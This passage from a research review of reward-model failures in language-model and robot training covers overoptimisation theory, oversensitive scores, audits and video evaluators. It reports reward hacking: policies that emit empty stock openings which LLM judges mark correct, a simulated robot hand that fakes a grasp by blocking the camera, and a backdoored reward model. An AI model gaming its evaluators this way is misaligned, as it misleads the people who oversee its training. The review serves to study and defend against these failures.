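where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data say nothing about any other answer, so the policy can't expect to do better than the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 per cent. The formula also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger K brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

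Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits. M and its square root fitted much worse, so the results clearly support slow growth but don't establish the exact formula. The study used neither human labels nor policies trained by reinforcement learning.

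### Low error, high regret

These experiments show that optimising an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy, but they don't show whether a low enough training error could prevent this. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) calls a training distribution safe if low error on it guarantees low regret, meaning that every policy that is optimal for any reward model with an average error of at most ε has regret below a chosen limit.

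Suppose that, when someone makes a dangerous request, a refusal is worth 0.9 and a harmful answer is worth 0. A reward model scores every answer correctly except for harmful answers in one odd style, with a cat emoji in place of each space, which it scores at 1. If such answers make up a thousandth of its training data, its average error is 0.001. The best policy under this reward model always answers in that style, and its regret is 0.9, the largest possible. (The emoji style comes from Fluri and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.)

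An average error below 0.0009 would rule this failure out, because a harmful answer needs 0.9 extra points to score as high as a refusal. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if the training data give every possible answer some probability, a small enough error ε makes the distribution safe. But ε has to shrink with the probability of the rarest answer, and a language model has so many possible answers that some must be extremely rare. Reaching such a low error could take an infeasibly long time.

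If the developer fixes ε first, a distribution is unsafe whenever some high-regret policy gives only answers that are rare enough in the data. If there are enough high-regret policies with no answers in common, no distribution is safe. If the example had 2,000 different odd styles, at least one would make up no more than 0.05 per cent of the data, so a developer who accepted an average error of 0.001 could not rule out the failure by collecting the data in different proportions. Adding a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem either if the worst policy's answers are rare enough in the data.

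These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can fit the data well, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

A bound from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separates the reward model's error on its training data from how far the policy has moved. Let D₀ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data, D the distribution under the new policy, and L the mean squared error of the reward model on D₀. Then

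$$\big|J_{\text{learned}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;C(\pi)\sqrt{L},\qquad C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

In the emoji example, L is 0.001 and its square root is 0.032. A policy that always answers in the odd style makes those answers a thousand times more common, so C is the square root of 1,000, or 31.6. The bound is then 1, equal to the gap between the learned value of 1 and the true value of 0. If the policy answers in that style half the time, C is about 15.8 and the bound is 0.5. This second policy has a KL divergence of only 2.8, below the limit of 3.2 for best-of-64 selection, so a moderate KL limit would not exclude it.

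The bound requires C to be finite, so it doesn't cover policies that give answers the training distribution could never contain. Developers also usually can't calculate L, because comparisons don't reveal the true reward. The formula therefore helps explain how a small error can grow, but it is hard to use to certify that a policy is safe.

### Checking the highest scores

Best-of-n selection depends mainly on the reward model's highest scores, which make up a small part of any average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this by ranking the answers to each prompt from 0, the lowest score, to 1, the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

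$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

With 64 answers, about half of the weight in this integral lies above the 99th percentile. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs include an answer from that top percentile, so a fault there has little effect on accuracy over all pairs.

Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse on average. They also show that when the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the effect of increasing n depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the selected answers keep improving on average. With Laplace errors, which produce extreme values more often, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, very high scores mostly reflect error, and the selected answer ends up no better on average than a random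 one. If errors are instead larger for bad answers than for good ones, even normal errors can make selection worse than choosing at random.

To see how often this happens, the researchers used public data with 32 answers per prompt and 13 learned reward models on five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations, they checked whether the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall. They found six such cases, all in Python programming. In one, the reward model was Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, and the program it scored highest out of 32 was correct 7.6 percentage points less often than a single sample.

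This check, called tail calibration, could serve as a warning sign. The researchers used half of the data to find bad tails and set a limit on n, then tested the limit on the other half. In the six bad cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points on average. But ordinary ranking accuracy on the same task was about as good at predicting where a limit would help. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't, tail calibration would correctly identify the riskier case 98.3 per cent of the time and ranking accuracy 97.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. So anyone who measured accuracy on programming specifically could have detected these faults. Both checks require answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and a good result for 32 answers does not guarantee a good result for 1,000.

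### Different scores for equally good answers

A reward model can also give different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. One of their prompts is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct, but the reward model Skywork V1 scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win that year, −18.8, which ranked him above Farah.

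Viswanathan and colleagues replaced accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is how often a better answer scores higher than a worse one, and specificity is how often two equally good answers get the same score. They treated two scores as the same if they differed by up to 10 per cent of the spread of scores for that prompt. They tested four leading reward models on prompts with several correct answers, and also tried a remedy that groups similar scores together.

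| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability after grouping | Specificity after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

Oversensitivity matters in reinforcement learning because common algorithms reward an answer for scoring above a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Even if all the answers are equally good, the policy can raise its score by learning whatever irrelevant feature the reward model favours. To test this, the researchers trained a reward model on comparisons between answers. In 80 per cent of them, the preferred answer was the one that followed instructions. In the other 20 per cent, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one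 hedged. A policy trained on the reward model's scores followed instructions better at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with "possibly".

The remedy scores each answer four times with small random parts of the network switched off, to get a rough estimate of uncertainty. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and gives each group a single whole-number score. This reduced the hedging. In 24 comparisons with the four real reward models, it improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, with Skywork V2 and a high KL penalty, average accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one of the three runs collapsed. With so few runs, this loss did not count as significant. The researchers also trained only one language model, with 8 billion parameters.

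Grouping can wrongly tie answers that differ. In the table, GRM gains the most specificity but also loses the most discriminative ability.

### Do larger reward models behave the same way?

Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models with at most 3 billion parameters. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large modern model five times just to vary the seed. More recent studies instead compare reward models built on different base models, which also differ in design and pretraining data.

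Two papers suggest that pretraining still affects how a reward model scores answers after it has learned from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models based on the open models Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. The two groups differed in how they scored words about agency (personal achievement) and communion (connection with others) as one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. More preference data reduced the difference, but a striking gap remained in one pair of models that had learned from over 630,000 preferences, and the method used to train that pair may have helped preserve it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour answers written by their own base model, whichever preference data they learned from.

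It is less clear how often current models disagree about the best answer for this reason. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared how three newer reward models, one of them with 13 billion parameters, ranked ten answers to each of 300 prompts. But these models had learned from different human preferences, so their disagreements could come from either the preference data or the pretraining.

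## AI judges that reward empty answers, and tests with edited inputs

The reward models described so far output a number. Developers also use ordinary language models as judges, asking them whether an answer is right. This is useful when a correct answer can take many forms, since a simple program might reject "one half" if the reference answer is 0.5. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge replies yes and 0 if it replies no.

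*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of such a judge. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its KL divergence from the initial policy rose sharply. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained model responded to 94 per cent of them with the same stock phrase for introducing a solution, and then stopped. Nearly all the other responses were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these empty responses correct.

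Reinforcement learning could find this flaw because the policy tried four responses to each question, and training made the rewarded ones more likely. As an invented example, suppose a model answers half its questions correctly and the judge accepts nine out of ten empty responses. If the model stops after its opening, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its true accuracy falls to zero.

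### What ordinary tests missed

The judge looked reliable on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 500 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was also right 94.3 per cent of the time on VerifyBench, a public test for judges that use reference answers. But the 500 answers were a model's attempts to solve the problems, so they test whether the judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but not what it does when there is no answer.

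To measure the flaw, the researchers wrote ten empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings in four languages. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets. Two sets contain general questions, and three contain mathematics, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). Every yes verdict is a false positive. The table gives the average percentage of yes verdicts over the ten responses, and the last column gives the highest percentage for any one response on any one test set.

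| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
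| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The last three judges are models trained specifically for this job, and Master-RM is the researchers' own. Such training doesn't guarantee safety, since General-Verifier accepted one of the openings as the answer to 87.0 per cent of the AIME problems. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

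Other responses besides these ten also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones similar in meaning to three of the openings, and tested six of the matches on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted these six 26.3 per cent of the time on average, and one of them 50.0 per cent of the time.

### Judges that may solve the problem themselves

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models did not consistently accept fewer empty responses. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with human ones (a kappa of 0.10). The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

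The researchers suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. Such a judge would mark any response correct if it had solved the problem correctly itself. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes openly compared its own solution with the reference, although the prompt told it to compare the response.

As a partial test, the researchers removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0 per cent to zero on AIME, and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on MATH. They therefore recommend leaving out the question when a judge marks mathematics. This is harder with general questions, because the judge may need to see the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

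The results support the suggested cause for Qwen2.5 on mathematics, but it can't be the whole explanation. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question reduced the rate only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0 per cent of the empty responses to AIME problems, though a model of that size can solve few of those problems. Zhao and colleagues call their explanation a preliminary hypothesis.

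Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either. This reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty answers on the multi-subject questions from 51.4 to 5.3 per cent, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning may lead the smaller judge to solve the problem itself, which would explain the increase, but the researchers did not test this.

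### Training a judge on openings without answers

To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty answers to a published set of 160,000 answers and verdicts. They made the empty answers by asking GPT-4o-mini to solve problems step by step and keeping only the first sentence of each response, which usually just restates the task. They labelled these answers wrong, checked that none matched the ten test responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

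The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1 per cent of the empty responses over all five test sets, compared with 12.6 per cent for the model it started from. It didn't become too strict with real answers, as its kappa with human verdicts was 0.90. On VerifyBench it scored 94.45 per cent, almost the same as the 94.3 per cent of Qwen2.5 72B, which accepted 66.8 per cent of the empty responses. Anyone who chose between the two judges on that benchmark would have had no reason to avoid the flawed one. (A harder version of VerifyBench did separate them, with 84.4 against 78.3 per cent.)

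Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on those examples alone, accepted only 1.1 per cent of the empty responses. Qwen2.5 72B had produced the labels, but its tendency to accept empty responses didn't carry over, because it had labelled ordinary answers, which it judges well. The extra 20,000 examples mainly reduced the worst-case rate, from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

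Fixed test responses do not show how reliable Master-RM would be against a policy optimising its verdicts. Such a policy might find phrases that nobody had thought to try, as the first policy did.

### Changing one thing at a time

Submitting an empty answer is an extreme form of a more general test, in which a tester edits an input and checks whether the score changes as it should. Some edits should lower the score, such as changing a number in a correct calculation, removing a premise that an argument needs, or deleting everything after the first line. For a robot's reward model, a tester can keep the video and change the instruction. Other edits should leave the score unchanged, such as a friendlier tone, a new layout, or filler.

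A reward model has to pass both the tests in which its score should stay the same and the tests in which its score should fall. A model that gives every answer the same score would pass all of the first kind and fail all of the second, while a model that reacts to any change in wording might do the reverse.

Edited inputs can separate correlated features, such as length and quality, because a tester can compare an answer with a padded version of it. The tester only needs to know which way the score should move, not the true reward of either version. But someone still has to check that the edit changed nothing else, since removing padding may also remove a useful caveat.

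### Measuring a loss of confidence

An edit to the input can narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers without changing which one scores higher, so the model's accuracy stays the same. For example, if a few typos in the prompt reduce the better answer's lead from 3 points to 0.2, its predicted chance of being chosen falls from 95 to 55 per cent.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure this predicted chance, which they call confidence, before and after each edit. Their audit covers ten kinds of edit that should make no difference, including noise in the user's prompt and changes in the style of the answers. For each pair of answers i, let Δᵢ be the confidence before the edit minus the confidence after it. The size of the effect is

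$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_i}.$$

The audit uses a permutation test to check whether a fall could be due to chance. If an edit had no systematic effect, each Δᵢ would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the result is as large as the one observed. A reward model fails the audit only if the fall is statistically significant and its size exceeds a limit the user has chosen. A significant fall may still be small enough for the user to tolerate. For example, with 1,000 pairs, an average fall of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would be highly significant, but ê would be only 0.2.

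Testing ten kinds of edit increases the risk of false alarms. If a reward model had no weaknesses and the ten tests were independent, a 5 per cent threshold for each would still produce at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time. Zang and colleagues adjust for this with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses they identify. They also report that the weaknesses their audit detects affect the performance of language models trained with the reward model.

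The audit tests for a fall in average confidence, so it can miss a weakness that affects only a few answers. It can also miss the effects of an edit that raises confidence in some pairs and lowers it in others. Someone who suspects either problem has to check the change in confidence for each pair.

### Using edits during training

Developers can also use edits while training a reward model. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes surface features of the preferred answer in each training pair, such as formatting or wordiness, and leaves the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged. The edits follow fixed rules, and automatic checks discard versions that differ too much from the original. If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one depends heavily on surface features, the method gives that pair less weight.

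Let m be the lead before an edit and m′ the lead after it. The sensitivity s of a pair is the average of |m − m′| over its edits, plus a penalty for edits that make the rejected answer win. The weight of the pair is then

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

If removing the headings from an answer reduces its lead from 1.2 to 0.9, then s is 0.3 and the pair has a weight of 0.7. If the lead falls to −0.1, s is at least 1.3 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

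Liu and colleagues trained two reward models with this method and tested them on RM-Bench, which includes a Hard section where superficial features often point to the wrong answer. Accuracy on that section rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for one with 8 billion. Overall accuracy rose from 69.0 to 73.1 per cent and from 72.2 to 74.2 per cent, respectively. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the Hard section, so these results do not show that either model has overcome its reliance on style. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the larger model's overall score hardly changed (67.9 to 68.0 per cent).

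The method has to recalculate the weights during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model did worse on the Hard section (38.5 per cent) than with no weighting. They suggest that a model that has not yet learned any preferences has not learned any shortcuts either, so its reactions to edits are misleading. Updating the weights more often steadily improved the results.

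The method edits only preferred answers, so it can miss a superficial feature that lowers the score of the rejected one. It also gives a pair less weight when an edit accidentally removes something that matters, even though the score should fall in that case.

### Searching for answers that the model scores wrongly

In all these audits, someone must decide in advance what to edit. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead use the reward model's scores to search for answers it misjudges. To find good answers with low scores, they start with a language model that tends to write good answers. At each step they choose among its five most likely next tokens, favouring those that lower the reward model's score but keep the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences and favour tokens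 that raise the score.

They compared this search with random changes and with asking a language model to vary a list of named attributes. Both alternatives found bad answers with high scores about as well as the search did, but were poor at finding good answers with low scores. The search missed some bad answers because it chose among only five tokens at each step. It found more of them when it could choose among ten or more, but the text became less readable.

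Pathmanathan and Huang then generated variants for 5 per cent of the training pairs, kept the ones that the reward model ranked wrongly, and retrained it with the correct labels. For one dataset, this added 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537. On average, the retrained models were less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling in the test answers, but slightly more by capital letters. Their accuracy on unedited answers fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on the other. Each test set contained 512 comparisons, so the drops were only three and nine comparisons.

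Retraining from scratch on all the data mattered. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5 per cent, little better than guessing.

This kind of search can find faults that nobody has thought of, but someone still has to read the examples to work out what they have in common. The search also relies on the language models to write answers that really are good or bad. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with two other language models, not with people.

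### Detecting edits from inside the reward model

Another approach is to examine a reward model's internal activity as well as its scores. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used such features to detect edits that had made a reward model rank two answers wrongly.

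The study started from pairs of answers that the reward model ranked correctly. In some pairs, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of each answer that most affected its score, until the ranking reversed. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. This second edit could reasonably change the ranking, since an answer that warns readers it may be misleading is arguably worse. The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish edited pairs from unedited ones.

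For one reward model with 8 billion parameters, a classifier using the model's raw internal activity detected rewording in a harmlessness dataset with 50.9 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. Using the autoencoder's features raised accuracy to 94.6 per cent. For the added phrases, accuracy rose from 68.9 to 93.9 per cent. The features also raised accuracy from 54.3 to 92.7 per cent for a reward model with a backdoor, meaning that it was trained on data that made it reverse its preferences whenever a particular word appeared in the prompt.

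Correcting the rankings was harder than detecting the edits. A learned correction based on the same features restored the right ranking in 81.3 per cent of the pairs with added phrases, but in only 20.5 per cent of the reworded ones. It also reversed a few correct rankings of unedited pairs. Each classifier had learned from examples of the edit it was meant to detect. The study reports that the features were useful for new variants of those edits, but this does not show that they would reveal a completely different weakness.

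### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing a bias found in an audit can redirect optimisation towards another. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and with quality. If developers stop rewarding one of them, a policy can still gain from the others, and the correction may make it rely on them more.

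A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the length and confidence of a language model's answers are normally distributed, with a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. Measure both in standard deviations. Let the reward model add g_L points for each unit of length and g_C for each unit of confidence, and let λ be the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy under this reward then moves the two averages by

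$$\text{length: } \frac{g_L - 0.5\,g_C}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{g_C - 0.5\,g_L}{\lambda}.$$

If all three constants are 1, both averages rise by 0.5. If the developer then removes the reward for length, setting g_L to zero, length falls by 0.5 instead of rising, and confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5. The reward for confidence has not changed, but the reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence. An audit of the original answers would show that the correction had removed the length bias and changed nothing else.

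Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a correction can succeed, strengthen another bias, or go too far and lower the true reward, all while producing the same results on a fixed set of audit answers. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer, because scores on those answers don't determine what an optimised policy will write. The proof doesn't establish how often corrections go wrong.

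Direct evidence comes from training a language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The experiment used two penalty strengths and four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer answers right on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without multiple-choice options. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

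The experiment does not show why confidence rose. The reward model may have favoured confident answers, as the argument supposes, or the language model may have dropped hedging only because it was under pressure to be brief. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have considered the correction a success. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

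Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another, though this doesn't mean that the methods failed. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their reward models on benchmarks but did not train a policy on them. Pathmanathan and Huang did train policies and found that the answers were no more harmful than before and about as readable, though slightly less varied by some measures.

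Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside accuracy. They prove that checking the optimised policy's own answers can distinguish a successful correction from the other outcomes if the tester tracks the features that matter. Checking these answers takes more computation than scoring a fixed test set, and it will still miss a shift towards a feature that nobody measures.

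## Video reward models that pass failed robot tasks

Robots often have to be judged from video, and two outcomes that look the same on camera get the same score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a system learned its reward from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. It fooled the evaluators because it appeared to be grasping the object.

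A single camera shows where an object lies across the picture but gives little information about its distance. A robot hand halfway between the lens and a ball covers the ball in the picture, just as it would if it were at the ball. The hand also looks twice as large, but only someone who knows how large it should look will notice, so the two positions are hard to tell apart. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because they would have lacked the same depth information. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

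### Near misses made from successful videos

Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, can now evaluate robot tasks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 episodes from real robots. Each model received an instruction and a video, and scored the final state from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means that the robot met every requirement, 4 that it missed one minor requirement, 3 that it made good progress but missed something major, 2 that it made a small but insufficient change, and 1 that it made no relevant change.

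Most public robot data consist of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to find or make failures. They took 1,000 test episodes from RoboArena, where people had scored real policies' attempts, including failed ones. The other 1,831 came from successful demonstrations in the Open X-Embodiment collection, and they used two methods to turn such demonstrations into failures.

Relabelling pairs the same video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if it was to clean the pot. Clipping cuts the video short without changing the instruction. Language models planned and wrote the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked that each score fitted its video. A person then checked every example in the test set and discarded those with unjustified scores.

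Relabelling and clipping videos are easy ways to produce examples of failure, but they leave some kinds out. A relabelled video shows a robot competently completing the wrong task, and a clipped video stops partway through a competent movement. Neither is likely to show a robot dropping an object or closing its gripper on air.

Coverage is also thin for objects that a robot fails to let go of. The researchers told the language model not to write instructions about releasing the gripper for scores of 2 to 4. A video clipped just before the release can show an object held above its target, but a missing release can count as minor under the scoring guidelines. A robot that never lets go can therefore earn a 4 if everything else is right.

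### How large the errors were

Lee and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always gave a score of 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows seven of the 22 models. The researchers trained the two RoboReward models themselves, on 45,072 other examples.

| Model | Rank | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
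|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

A typical model was therefore wrong by almost a full point on average. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, except the researchers' own. Errors also varied widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

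The overall error weights the benchmark's 23 groups of videos equally, so RoboArena counts for only a twenty-third of the result, even though it supplies over a third of the episodes and all the failures of real policies. GPT-5 mini came fifth on RoboArena alone. It may also have had an advantage on the other groups, since it had helped choose which examples to keep.

The average error also doesn't show how large the individual mistakes are. A model that is off by one point on 80 per cent of episodes and a model that is off by four points on 20 per cent both have an average error of 0.8. The first can still rank most successes above most failures, but the second sometimes gives a complete failure the top score, which reinforcement learning can exploit.

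Lee and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics. In one video, a robot was told to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. It carried the toy over the towel but was still holding it when the video ended, and the model gave it 5 out of 5. The model also gave a 5 to a robot that failed to open a drawer and a 2 to one that opened it.

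When the researchers asked the model to describe the monkey video, it wrote that the gripper lowered the toy onto the cloth. They conclude that the model invented the placement and that this led to the wrong score. But the description came from a separate prompt, so it doesn't prove how the model arrived at the score. The paper also describes the last frame inconsistently, once as obviously showing the toy in the air and once as ambiguous. If the view was ambiguous, the model had the same difficulty as the evaluators in 2017, but it still shouldn't have been certain of success.

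### Training a real robot on the scores

To see whether these errors matter in practice, Lee and colleagues used three sources of reward to train a robot arm on two tasks. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models gave their usual scores from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
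| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B was clearly useful, despite an average error of two-thirds of a point on the benchmark. The person's rewards did better on both tasks, but only by five successes on one and two on the other, and 20 trials are too few to measure the gaps precisely. Gemini's rewards barely helped on the monkey task, where it had rewarded a toy in mid-air.

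The synthetic failures probably contributed to RoboReward's success, but the evidence is indirect. When Lee and colleagues trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model without them, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, however, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the synthetic failures and 0.797 without). The large gain therefore came from test videos whose failures the researchers had made in the same way as the training ones. Training without the synthetic failures still included real ones from RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot. The benchmark has no natural failures from other robots, so it can't show whether the synthetic ones help there.

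### When accuracy predicts success

Lee and colleagues also report a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. They took reward models at different stages of training, measured their errors on held-out episodes from three simulated tasks, and trained policies on each. They conclude that held-out accuracy is an effective guide to a reward model's usefulness, whereas Tien and colleagues had found highly accurate rewards that produced bad policies.

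The difference could come from how well the held-out episodes cover the kinds of failure a policy will produce while it learns. If they include those kinds of failure, a reward model that scores the episodes correctly will be hard to exploit. Tien and colleagues' reward produced an arm that spun faster than any in their test recordings. But Lee and colleagues do not say which failures their held-out episodes contained, so we can't tell from their result how much coverage matters.

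The two studies also compared rewards across different ranges of accuracy, which could produce the same contrast. The reward models in *RoboReward* ranged from one with no training on the task to fully trained ones. A model that can hardly recognise success would be expected to produce a worse policy than one that usually can, and such a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Tien and colleagues compared rewards that were all accurate, where small differences in test error may reveal little.

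The policies in *RoboReward* also had less freedom to exploit an error. They began with movements learned from demonstrations, and training only changed the random noise from which the policy generated those movements, which makes it harder to discover something as strange as a spinning arm. Even a policy that did so could earn at most 5 points per episode, while Tien and colleagues' rewards had no such limit and could grow with the arm's speed.

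The correlation is therefore good evidence for choosing between poor and good reward models when training keeps the policy close to demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between two good ones, or when the policy is trained from scratch. A direct test would be to collect episodes from each policy after training and measure the reward model's error on them. If the error is much larger than on the held-out episodes, the policy has moved into situations that those episodes didn't cover.

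### Scores that contradict comparisons

A reward model's scores for individual videos can also conflict with its own comparisons between them. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to score robot videos and answers to questions about them, and also to compare these items in pairs. In 20.15 per cent of the pairs in the training data, the item that lost the comparison had the higher score. Human judgements agreed better with the comparisons than with the scores, so the researchers used the comparisons to correct the scores.

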